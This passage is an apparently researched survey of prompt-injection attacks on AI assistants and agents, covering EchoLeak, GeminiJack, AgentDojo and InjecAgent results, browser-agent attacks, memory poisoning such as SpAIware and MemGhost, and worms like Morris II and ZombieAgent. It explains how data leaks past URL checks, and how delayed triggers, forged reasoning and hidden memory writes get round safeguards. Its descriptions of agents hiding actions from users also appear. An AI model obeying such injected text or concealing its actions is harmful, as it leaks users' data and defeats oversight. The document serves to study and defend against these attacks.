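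The last safeguard was the Content Security Policy, which had stopped the Bing Chat attack of 2023. Copilot's policy allowed a Teams address that generates previews of web content. The browser contacted that address, and Microsoft's server then requested the attacker's address, which contained the stolen data. The trusted domain hosted a service that anyone could use to send data out, as in the case of Superhuman and Google Forms.

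Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw in its hosted service, and the advisory appeared on 11 June 2025. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers, and gives severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both records describe a leak that an attacker can cause over a network without an account or any action by the user. "Zero-click" is accurate for EchoLeak but can mislead, because an employee who never used Copilot would not have leaked anything.

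Fixing the link filter or removing the Teams address would close this route, but the same searches would still cover both outsiders' mail and confidential files.

### GeminiJack and the cases of 2026

Google's equivalent product had a very similar flaw. Gemini Enterprise answers employees' questions from Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs and other company sources. Noma Security, which also found ForcedLeak, discovered in June 2025 that an outsider could plant instructions in any of these sources and reported the flaw to Google the same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. Noma published the attack in December under the name GeminiJack.

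The attacker shares a document or sends an invitation or email that contains instructions for Gemini. An employee later runs an ordinary search, such as one about budgets, and the index returns the planted item. According to Intrinsec, Gemini then follows the instructions to search for other sensitive material and puts what it finds in an image's URL. The employee never has to open the planted item, which stays in the index and could trigger the attack again when another employee asks about the same subject.

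The planted text can therefore do more than leak what is retrieved with it, because it can make the model run a new search of the attacker's choosing. This means the text only has to match some common question, whereas in PoisonedRAG it had to match the exact question whose answer the attacker wanted to change. That is much easier in a company, where an outsider can't know what an employee will type but can safely guess that somebody will ask about budgets.

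Google patched both Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search, a related product for building search tools. Noma, the security company that discovered the flaw, called it "an architectural weakness in the way enterprise AI systems interpret information", as quoted in SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*. Slack, Microsoft and Google had all built assistants that could be attacked in the same way, so the description is hard to dispute, even though Noma has an interest in presenting its discovery as a problem with the whole industry.

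Intrinsec describes two comparable cases from 2026. One is GrafanaGhost, also from Noma, which targeted Grafana, software that displays measurements from a company's computer systems. Text from outside reached Grafana's AI assistant, which then loaded an image from the attacker's server using a web address that contained company data. The attack had to bypass both the model's guardrails and a check on web addresses.

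Copirate 365, another attack of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot, was presented at the hacking conference DEF CON and registered as CVE-2026-24299. An injection made Copilot search for emails, passwords and files from SharePoint, Microsoft's document store. It could also store instructions in Copilot's long-term memory. The attack sent the data out in a request for a font instead of an image. A Content Security Policy has separate rules for images, scripts and fonts, and the font rule allowed the request in several applications, including Copilot.

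## Tool results and screens read by agents, from 2024

GeminiJack relied on Gemini's ability to run further searches, but agents can do more than search. By 2024, developers were connecting models to calendars, payment services and web browsers and letting the model choose which tool to use next. An outsider could try to redirect the rest of the agent's work through text that one of those tools returned.

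### The agent loop

Suppose Nora asks her assistant to reply to every supplier who is waiting for a delivery date. The developer can't write the steps into the program because nobody knows in advance how many emails that involves. The model chooses them one at a time, in the same loop it used to find the surveyor's invoice. It decides what to do next, sometimes writing down a plan, and makes a tool call. After reading the result, it either makes another call or gives a final answer, which ends the loop.

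A tool result stays in the context, so it can affect every later call. It also arrives in the middle of a task, when the model needs something to act on, and the user often wants the model to act on it. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for agents under attack, includes a task in which the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file. The agent has to take the payment details from that file. A rule that tool results must never influence the agent's actions would block this task along with the attacks.

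### Borrowed authority and the confused deputy

An injection that succeeds in this loop also lets the attacker use Nora's permissions. This borrowed authority is an example of what computer scientists call the confused deputy problem. Norm Hardy, a programmer, described the original case in 1988. A compiler, a program that translates source code, ran on a computer that many customers shared. It had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. Customers could choose a file for its debugging output. One of them entered the name of the billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's rights.

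Hardy proposed passing the permission along with the file name, so that the compiler would use the customer's rights for the customer's file. That works when a program can determine who supplied each value. When Nora's assistant sends an email, the mail server can verify that the request came with her login, but not whether the address came from Nora, a supplier or a stranger's message.

Giving an agent fewer tools reduces what an attacker can make it do. But in 17% of the AgentDojo test cases, the tools required for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack.

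### Two benchmarks from 2024

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker instructions, giving 1,054 cases. Every request needs a tool that returns text an outsider could have written, such as a product review, a shared note or an email. Thirty of the attacker instructions would harm the user directly, for instance by transferring money or unlocking the front door, and 32 would steal data. In one case, the user asks for reviews of a dentist, and a review contains an instruction to book an appointment.

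Each test begins just after the tool returns its result. A direct attack succeeds if the agent's next action is the harmful call. Data theft takes two steps, because the agent has to fetch the data and then email it to the attacker.

GPT-4, given written instructions on how to call tools, carried out the attack in 24% of cases. Putting an override before the attacker's instruction raised the rate to 47%. A version of GPT-4 specially trained to call tools carried out the attack in about 7% of cases, with or without the override. On Claude 2, the override cut the rate from 11% to 3%, perhaps because its wording was already well known. In the theft cases, GPT-4 sent the private data 98% of the time once it had fetched it, so nearly all the failed thefts failed at the fetching step.

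InjecAgent assumes the agent has already made the right first call, and it excludes invalid outputs from these rates. AgentDojo has the agent work through the entire task in one of four simulated environments filled with dummy data.

| Environment | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Test cases | Example of an attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 | Email a security code to the attacker |
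| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | Send a colleague a phishing link |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | Reserve the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | Transfer as much money as possible |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | |

After each run, ordinary code checks the state of the environment to determine whether the attack worked. In the banking cases, for example, it can check whether money has gone to the attacker's account. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. Similar code checks whether the agent finished the user's task, since an agent that does nothing would resist every attack but be useless to the user.

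In 2024 no model completed more than 66% of the tasks, even without an attack. The main attack was a message, presented as an important note from the user, telling the model to do the attacker's task first. It succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases when it used the correct names of the user and the model. With either name wrong, the rate fell to about 23%. In the Slack environment, where attackers controlled much of the text the tools returned, the success rate against GPT-4o was 92%. One attacker goal in the travel tasks, which required both making an expensive booking and emailing the user's personal details, was never achieved.

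More capable models were easier to attack, as they had been in the 2022 tests on GPT-3. This is partly because a weak model may attempt the attacker's task but fail to complete it.

### AgentDojo scores in 2026

AgentDojo has since grown to over 900 task combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) uses it to compare 13 models from six providers. The most recent scores are in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers 11 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model ran on 949 attacked cases in a modified version of the benchmark, with no added warning about injections. The table shows eight of the 11 models.

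| Model | Attack success rate | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 91.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 93.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.6% | 92.8% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 87.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 85.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 75.3% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 83.5% |

The earlier link between capability and vulnerability does not hold in this group, since the four models with the lowest attack success rates each completed more than 90% of the tasks. The rates also vary widely between models. An agent built on Inkling 1T follows the same hostile message almost half the time, while one built on Kimi K3 almost never does.

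Reflection AI ran every model in its own agent software, which cuts tool results to 2,000 characters, so these scores aren't directly comparable with those of 2024. A bigger limitation is that every model faced one fixed message, AgentDojo's default attack. Its template is public, so developers may well have trained their models against it. A score of 0.0% means that this message failed 949 times, which is little evidence of how a model would do against an attacker who rewrites the message after each failure.

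### Public competitions

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, has paid people to do that rewriting. Together with government institutes and AI developers, it runs public competitions in which anyone can attack simulated agents for prize money.

The first large competition to attack AI agents ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), nearly 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built with 22 models, and over 62,000 succeeded. Participants broke every model in every kind of scenario. They could attack directly, by writing to the agent as its user, or indirectly, by planting text in the data its tools returned. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect attacks in 27.1%. When the goal was to make the agent take a forbidden action, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%.

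These rates are higher than the per-attempt rate of about 3.4% (62,000 out of 1.8 million) because they are shares of user sessions. The gap between direct and indirect attacks is good evidence that tool results are the more effective entry point for attackers, but it isn't conclusive because participants chose where to spend their effort and the two groups of attacks did not cover identical scenarios.

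*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition that allowed only indirect attacks. In most of its 41 scenarios, an attack had to cause a harmful action and keep the agent's final reply from revealing it. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant for urgent emails. Text in a marketing email tells the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user gets a tidy summary and misses the deadline. A log of the tool calls would show what happened, but these logs are often too long for people to check.

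The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Participants found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scored scenarios and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Scores on a difficult science test did not predict resistance. Kimi K2 scored about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro on the test, but only 4.8% of attacks on it succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a company's training methods matter more to resistance than the model's capability.

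Forged structure was prominent among the successful attacks. Fake reasoning written to look like the model's own had the highest success rate of any strategy, which fits what Ye and colleagues found with their probes. One template presented the situation as a simulation with its own control panel. With minor changes, it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

Attacks that beat the most resistant model also worked well on the others. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded on each of the other models between 44 and 81% of the time, whereas none of those developed on the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model a product uses would therefore do best to develop attacks on the most resistant one.

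Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn, because participants could see the conversation and knew which tool call to cause. Real attackers usually have to guess both. But the rates also include beginners' failures and early drafts, while a real attacker would send only the version that worked best in testing. In the rerun, which used only attacks that had already worked on at least one model, success rates ranged from 2.5% for Opus 4.5 to 53% for Qwen3 VL. An attacker with equally good information could therefore exceed the upper bound.

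### System cards and the number of attempts

AI developers now report the results of prompt injection tests in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. The reported attack success rates depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. At 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

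The table collects figures from recent cards and the tests they cite. The Claude Opus 4.5 figure is from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures are from VentureBeat. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the results of a Gray Swan benchmark for several companies' models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers OpenAI's own test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

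| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 1, 10, 100 | 4.7%, 33.6%, 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent operating a screen, no safeguards | 1, 200 | 17.8%, 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 1, 15 | 0.5%, 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Same | 1, 15 | 0.2%, 2.0% |
| Muse Spark | Same | 15 | 16.5% |
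| GPT-5.6 Sol | Same | 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, indirect injection | Average per attempt | 3.77% |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differ by a factor of ten on the same benchmark. In OpenAI's test, direct attacks on Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time, so the gap between the two routes seen in the 2025 competition remains. These figures date from July and August 2026, and both companies have since released newer models, including the one described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

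The formula fits these results poorly. At 4.7% per attempt, it predicts that 100 attempts on Opus 4.5 would succeed at least once 99% of the time, but the test found 63%. This is probably because some scenarios are easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks on a model always fail in nine scenarios out of ten and succeed 10% of the time in the tenth. The average success rate is 1%, for which the formula predicts that 100 attempts on each scenario would break 63% of them, but they would break only about 10%. The formula therefore overstates how many scenarios an attacker can break, but 100 attempts would still almost certainly break a product that resembles the tenth scenario.

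Gray Swan's automated attacker had up to 200 attempts per scenario against Beam. Individual injections rarely worked, but in most scenarios the attacker found one that did, so Reflection AI reports success rates both per attempt and per scenario.

Results also vary with what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed, although the same model was the most vulnerable in the table when it operated a screen. Safeguards outside the model reduced the 78.6% rate to 57.1%. For Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, VentureBeat reports that 7.03% of attempts succeeded, or 2.09% with safeguards. The two coding tests may have used different tasks and attacks, so Opus 4.8 isn't necessarily weaker than Opus 4.6.

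Browser agents have improved the most in published tests. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in a browser against an attacker with 100 attempts per environment, and measured an attack success rate of 8.0%, or 1.4% with improved safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2% in similar scenarios. The Decoder says this result is for Anthropic's own software, so it may not apply to another company's browser agent built on the same model.

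### Agents that read screens and browse

A computer-use agent works through the same interface as a person. A program takes a screenshot, the model chooses an action such as a click, and the program performs it and takes another screenshot. The model reads the screen instead of a tool result, so anyone who can put something on the screen, even an advertisement or a comment, has an entry point.

In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (2024), Yanzhe Zhang, Tao Yu and Diyi Yang showed agents pop-up windows that people usually recognise and ignore. The agents clicked on them 86% of the time on average, and their success at their assigned tasks fell by 47%. Telling the agents to ignore pop-ups did little to help.

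The agents in that study used models from 2024. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, attacks placed in sidebars, advertisements and similar spots succeeded in 1.1% of attempts against Opus 4.5 and 16.2% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models were more vulnerable to these attacks than to attacks through ordinary tools, although across all models the attacks through ordinary tools succeeded more often.

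Browser agents work in a browser where the user is already logged in to many sites. Browsers normally stop one website's code from reading another site's pages, but an agent can open both sites, so this separation no longer protects the user.

In August 2025, Brave, which makes a web browser, published an attack on Comet, a competing browser with a built-in agent from the search company Perplexity. The attack used instructions hidden in a comment on Reddit, a discussion site. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the agent followed the hidden instructions. It looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account, requested a one-time login code, read the code in the user's Gmail and posted the address and the code as a reply to the comment. The attacker could then log in as the user. Brave had reported the flaw in July and found Perplexity's first fix incomplete.

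HashJack, an attack that the security company Cato Networks published in November 2025, hides instructions for a browser's AI assistant in a link to a legitimate website. A web address can end with a # sign and further text, which normally tells the browser which part of a page to show. An attacker could put instructions after the # sign and share the link. The browser doesn't send this text to the website, so neither the site's owner nor a filter that inspects network traffic could see the injection, but the assistant received it as part of the address.

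Cato's attack affected Comet, Microsoft's Copilot in the Edge browser and Google's Gemini in Chrome. Perplexity and Microsoft fixed it, while Google treated the behaviour as intended. The damage depended on what each assistant could do. Comet could send data to the attacker's server by itself. An assistant that only displayed answers could show the user a false support number or a malicious link.

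A flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, let any other extension in the same browser make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar, without the model making any mistake. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that the security company Manifold Security published the flaw in July. Claude for Chrome offers nine built-in tasks and starts one when the user clicks, but it did not check that a person had made the click, so another extension could forge it with six lines of code. Manifold rated the flaw high, and critical for users who had allowed Claude to act without asking, because Claude then read their data silently.

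The victim must already have installed a hostile extension, which is a much harder condition to meet than opening a web page. Otherwise the case resembles Reprompt, because the software again labelled an outsider's command as the user's own.

### Running up the bill

Some attackers may only want an agent to waste money. Long tasks are expensive because the model rereads the entire context after every tool call. If the context starts with $b$ tokens and each call adds $a$ more, a task that runs the model $n$ times makes it read

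$$nb + a\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. With a starting context of 4,000 tokens and 1,000 more per call, three runs come to 15,000 tokens and 30 runs to 555,000. Ten times as many runs cost 37 times as much, although many providers charge less for text they have processed before.

*Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes an attack that uses this growth. The attacker controls a tool that the agent calls through MCP and changes the text around its results so that the agent keeps making wordy calls before it gets what it asked for. The tool eventually returns the correct result, so the user has no obvious reason to complain. In tests with six models, the attack raised the cost of a task by up to 658 times.

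That figure is a maximum, and it applies when the attacker runs a tool the victim has chosen to connect. Limiting the length of each model output doesn't stop the attack, because the cost accumulates over many outputs. Limiting the total number of calls or tokens per task would cap the loss, but it would also cut off some legitimate long tasks.

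## Stored memory and messages between agents, from 2024

A hostile tool result can redirect an agent only while it remains in the context. The application normally discards the context when the conversation ends, so the attacker's text can affect later conversations only if it is stored somewhere the application will read again.

Injected text can stay in a document, email or calendar entry until a search or tool call retrieves it, as GeminiJack's planted instructions did. It can also get into the assistant's memory, which many assistants load at the start of every session, whatever the user asks. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates persistence that depends on retrieval from persistence that doesn't.

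An outsider usually can't write to an assistant's memory directly, so the attacker first needs an injection that makes the assistant save the attacker's text.

### Spyware in ChatGPT's memory

OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT in February 2024 and extended it to most users that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). The model saves a memory by calling a tool. In May 2024, Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that a web page could make the model call this tool and save a false memory. OpenAI closed the report, classifying it as a model safety issue and not a security concern.

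In June he sent a more serious version, which Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes:

1. The user asks ChatGPT's Mac app to look at a web page or document that contains the attacker's instructions.
2. These make the model save a memory, which tells it to leak each conversation through the web address of a picture, as in the Bing Chat attack of 2023.
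3. The user later starts a new conversation about something else. The memory is in the context, so the model follows it.
4. This happens again with each message, so the attacker receives both what the user types and what ChatGPT answers. The picture can be invisible.

In December 2023, OpenAI added a check on image URLs to block such leaks, but each app had to run the check itself, and only the web version did. The iPhone app remained vulnerable, and OpenAI then released the Mac and Android apps without the check. Memory made this much more serious, because one visit to a malicious page could now expose every later conversation.

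OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September 2024 by blocking the pictures used to send data out, but web pages could still write memories. An attacker could still plant a false fact, and anyone who found another way to send data out could have revived the spyware. Rehberger advised users to review their saved memories from time to time and delete any they didn't recognise.

Embrace The Red also pointed out that a memory could make ChatGPT collect new instructions from the attacker's server. Rehberger demonstrated this in October 2024. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, call this kind of setup a command-and-control channel, the usual term for the link an attacker uses to direct installed malware. The attacker can then change the instructions without reaching the victim again.

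### A calendar invitation that waits for "thanks"

Nassi and colleagues attacked Google's Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. Gemini divides its work among several agents. One reads the calendar, another controls home devices, and a central model called the orchestrator decides which to use. The calendar agent can't start the home agent, and each agent's context is private, but the orchestrator reads whatever an agent returns.

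In one demonstration, an invitation opened the windows of a flat:

1. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with the injection in its title. Under permissive calendar settings, the event appears in the calendar even if the victim never responds.
2. The victim asks Gemini about the week's events, and the calendar agent returns the title with the others. It begins with forged markers for the end of the event list.
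3. The instructions tell Gemini to do nothing until the user types a word such as "thanks".
4. The victim thanks Gemini, and the orchestrator has the home agent open the windows.

The delay gets the attack past a safeguard. Some applications don't let an agent change its plan after it reads outside data, but this call comes in a new turn that the user started. Brodt and colleagues explain that the text from the earlier turn is still in the orchestrator's context and takes effect in the new turn. The delay also makes it harder for the victim to connect the open window with the invitation. Rehberger had already used a delayed trigger to write to Gemini's memory.

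With similar invitations, Nassi and colleagues switched on a boiler and lights, deleted a calendar event, started a Zoom call that filmed the user, and opened a web page that revealed the phone's rough location. They also stole meeting titles and, using an email, the subject of another message. The attacks that launched other apps worked only on Android. They count 14 attack scenarios, but they rely on Rehberger's earlier work for planting disinformation in memory, and they describe their email worm as something attackers could build from the data theft.

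The researchers rated the risks with a method adapted from one that carmakers use. The impact score reflected the worst of four kinds of harm: financial, operational, physical or psychological, and loss of privacy. The likelihood score was the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, including the expertise an attacker needs and how long the preparation takes. Of the 14 risks, they rated four as critical (the worm, filming the user, opening the windows and stealing emails), two as very high and four as high. The paper reports that 73% were rated high or above, but ten out of 14 is 71%.

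"Likelihood" here means how easy an attack is to carry out. The researchers report no success rates over repeated attempts, and an easy attack can still be rare if few people have a reason to try it.

They then estimated that five defences, including strict separation between agents and user confirmation before an action that relies on outside data, would leave no risk above medium. That result is fragile, because the new likelihood score of 1.17 is just under the 1.2 limit for "unlikely". They assumed an attacker would need many months to find a way round the defences. If somebody published a working bypass, preparation would take less than a day, the score would rise to 1.67, and the six most serious risks would be high again.

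Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. Before they published the paper in August, Google had added more confirmation requests for sensitive actions, stricter handling of suspicious links, and classifiers that look for injected instructions. In a response printed in the paper, Google says it reran the original attacks and many variations to check the changes. It also calls the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on their own accounts with a real boiler. Google tested the fixes internally, so the results can't show how well the fixes resist an outsider who adapts the attack.

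### Tests of memory poisoning

Other researchers have measured how often false or hostile entries in an agent's memory change its behaviour. Three of these tests differ mainly in the attacker's access. In AgentPoison (2024), the attacker can insert entries directly. In MINJA (2025), the attacker can only have ordinary conversations with the agent. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* summarises the MINJA results. In MemGhost, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, the attacker needs only an email address.

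| Attack | Access the attacker needs | What must happen later | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | Permission to add entries to the memory, and an encoder to tune them against | A request contains the attacker's trigger phrase | Above 80% |
| MINJA | An account with an agent whose users share one memory | Another user asks about the targeted subject | Above 70% |
| MemGhost | The victim's email address | The user asks a related question in a new session | 71.4% or 87.5%, depending on the agent |

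AgentPoison targets agents that look up past examples before they act. The attacker plants poisoned examples in the agent's memory and tunes a short trigger phrase so that the encoder places any request containing it close to those examples. Requests without the phrase retrieve ordinary examples, so the agent behaves normally. The poisoned examples made up less than 0.1% of the memory. But someone has to get the examples into the memory and the phrase into the user's request, so the high success rate applies to an attacker with a great deal of control.

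In MINJA, the agent itself writes the poisoned entries to its memory. The attacker asks it a series of questions with extra reasoning steps attached, such as treating one patient's records as another's. The agent saves its answers as examples for later, and the attacker gradually removes the extra text until the saved questions look normal. When another user asks about the first patient, the agent finds these examples and repeats the false step. TechRadar reports that more than 95% of attempts got a bad entry into memory, but notes that the conditions were idealised. The attack also can't reach a user whose assistant keeps its memory separate from everyone else's.

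The MemGhost attack plants false memories in personal agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that reads the user's email, runs scheduled jobs and keeps its memory in text files. The agent can edit these files and loads the main ones in every session. In one test case, the attack planted a false memory that the user's daily limit on the payment service Zelle had risen to $10,000, according to The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026).

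The researchers counted an attack as successful only if all of these held:

- **Injection:** the agent saved the false memory.
- **Stealth:** its visible reply didn't reveal that it had done so.
- **Effect:** the memory changed its behaviour in a later session.

Attackers have difficulty staying hidden because models tend to report what they have done, and a user who reads "I've updated your payment limit" can undo the change. Simply telling the agent to save something and not mention it mostly failed.

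The attacker also gets one attempt and no feedback. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a stand-in agent and trained a second model to write emails against it, rewarding emails that got the memory saved without making the reply look unusual. The trained model wrote each attack email in a single attempt, without contact with the real target. On 56 cases held out of training, the full attack succeeded 87.5% of the time against OpenClaw running GPT-5.4 and 71.4% against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code and running Sonnet 4.6. It also succeeded in more than 80% of cases on two other agent frameworks and on a memory kept in a vector index.

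The Hacker News points out that these figures come from background runs, in which the agent checks the mailbox on a schedule and may send the user no message. The attack generally succeeded less often when the user had asked for the check and could read the reply. The tests began with the email already in the inbox, so they don't show how many such emails a spam filter would catch. A user who opened the memory files would find the false note, but the researchers plausibly assume that few people do.

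Such a delay also makes attacks harder to detect in testing. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* gives a researcher's account of 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory. Some used a trigger, while others shifted the agent's behaviour slowly over many interactions. The steps looked normal until the effect appeared, so checks that judged each step separately could miss both kinds of attack, and a test that ends with the first conversation would miss them too.

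### Companies that plant recommendations

The clearest use of memory poisoning outside research has been in marketing. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported on "Summarize with AI" buttons that companies had put on their websites. Clicking one opened the visitor's assistant with a message already filled in, using the same kind of link as Reprompt. The message asked for a summary of the page and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

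Over 60 days, Microsoft found more than 50 different messages of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries. These numbers count attempts, not how many assistants saved the instruction or how many people received a slanted recommendation because of it. Microsoft said it had added protections to Copilot and could no longer reproduce some of the behaviour reported earlier.

The companies did not have to break into any system, and they may well have seen the buttons as a form of search engine optimisation. But users can find it hard to distinguish a saved preference for one supplier from one they expressed themselves. If Nora clicked such a button on a building supplier's website, her assistant could favour that supplier when she asked for a price comparison months later.

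O'Flaherty (2026) reports in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that demonstrations of memory poisoning still come mainly from researchers and that attackers do not yet use it widely.

### The Morris II email worm

A stored instruction that copies itself can spread from one assistant to the next without further work by the attacker. Software that spreads this way is called a worm. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built one for email assistants and named it Morris II, after the first internet worm, which a Cornell student released in 1988.

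The target was an assistant that answers incoming emails automatically and stores all correspondence in a searchable index. For each new email it retrieves the $k$ most relevant earlier ones. The worm is a text $x$ that makes the model $G$ include $x$ in its output along with something harmful:

$$G(w \parallel x \parallel y) \rightarrow \text{payload} \parallel x$$

Here $w$ and $y$ are whatever comes before and after the text in the context, and the payload was private data from the victim's other emails. The worm spreads as follows:

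1. The attacker emails the worm to the first victim, whose assistant answers and stores the exchange.
2. A second person, who has nothing to do with the attacker, writes to the first victim about something else.
3. The first victim's assistant searches its index for related emails and retrieves the worm among them.
4. The model follows the worm's instructions. Its reply contains the worm, and after it the email addresses and phone numbers from the retrieved emails.
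5. The assistant sends this reply to the second person, whose own assistant stores it. That assistant can now infect others.

In step 2, the worm stays inactive until someone writes to the infected assistant. The private data also goes to that person, so the attacker has to collect it, for instance by writing to an infected assistant and reading the reply.

Cohen and colleagues tested this with 50 real emails from one researcher's account. Each of the 25 received emails served in turn as the new message, while the others and the worm made up the index. The table shows how the results changed with $k$.

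| Model | Emails retrieved ($k$) | Chance that the worm was among them | Copied itself and leaked data once retrieved | Spread to a new assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 5–15 | 5–10% | 100% | Once in 10–20 emails |
| Gemini Pro | 20–30 | 20–60% | 40–80% | Once in 2–5 |
| Gemini Pro | 35–50 | 65–100% | 0–30% | About once in 10 |
| GPT-4 | 5–10 | 5–10% | 100% | Once in 10–20 |
| GPT-4 | 15–50 | 10–100% | 30–50% | Once in 2–5 |

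A larger $k$ makes the search more likely to return the worm but the model less likely to copy it exactly. The researchers counted only exact copies, though an inexact one might still have worked. But they counted a leak as successful if it contained even one genuine item.

The size of the index matters more. It held only 50 emails, so at $k=50$ the search returned all of them. In a mailbox with thousands of messages, a general request for a meeting would rarely be among the ten most relevant, unless the attacker wrote it to match a common subject. A revised version of the study used a larger set. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives its size as 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one configuration, about one in five messages the worm generated still reached a new assistant, but the set had only 100 messages per person.

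Cohen and colleagues also built a variant that infects an assistant and spreads in one step, without waiting for another email. They hid the instruction in a picture attached to a message. The model's answer about the picture determined what the assistant did next, and the altered picture produced the answer that made the assistant forward the email.

The researchers ran all of this on virtual machines on their laptops, using an assistant they had written, to avoid releasing a worm. The assistant sent its replies without human review. The worm's text appeared twice in plain view at the top of each reply, so a person reviewing drafts before they were sent would have had a good chance of stopping it.

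Software can also look for self-copying, since a worm's output has to resemble part of its input. Cohen and colleagues' detector compares the two. It caught every worm in their main test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages.

### Spread between agents and through code

Some applications divide a task among several agents, and an injection can spread through the messages they pass to each other. Lee and Tiwari showed this in 2024 on simulated groups of agents with an attack they called Prompt Infection, which *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) counts among the first self-spreading attacks on agents. In one scenario, an agent that reads outside documents picks up the injection and repeats it in its message to the next agent. That agent adds internal data and passes everything to a third, which can run code and sends the data to the attacker. The chain as a whole is exposed to outsiders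 and can send data out, even though no single agent has both properties. Giving each agent fewer tools therefore protects less than it seems to if the agents trust one another's messages.

AgentHopper, which Rehberger published in August 2025, is a proof-of-concept worm that spreads through code repositories, the shared folders where programmers keep their projects. When a coding agent reads an infected repository, the injected text makes it download and run a program. The program adds the injection to other repositories on the same computer and uploads the changes, so colleagues' agents will read them too. Rehberger wrote separate instructions for several coding agents, including GitHub Copilot and Amazon Q, so the infection could move from one product to another. Because ordinary code does the copying, the worm doesn't depend on a model reproducing a long text word for word. The vendors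 had fixed the flaws it relied on.

In January 2026 the security company Radware published ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT accounts connected to services such as Gmail. Brodt and colleagues class it as combining always-loaded memory with self-copying. A shared file made ChatGPT save a memory telling it to look for the attacker's emails in the inbox and carry out any instructions in them, so the attacker could keep sending it commands. Another part of the attack collected email addresses from the victim's mailbox so that the hostile message could go to those people next. ChatGPT by then refused to build new web addresses from private data, so Radware supplied a ready-made web address for each letter and had the model open them in the order that spelled out the data. OpenAI had fixed the flaw in December 2025.

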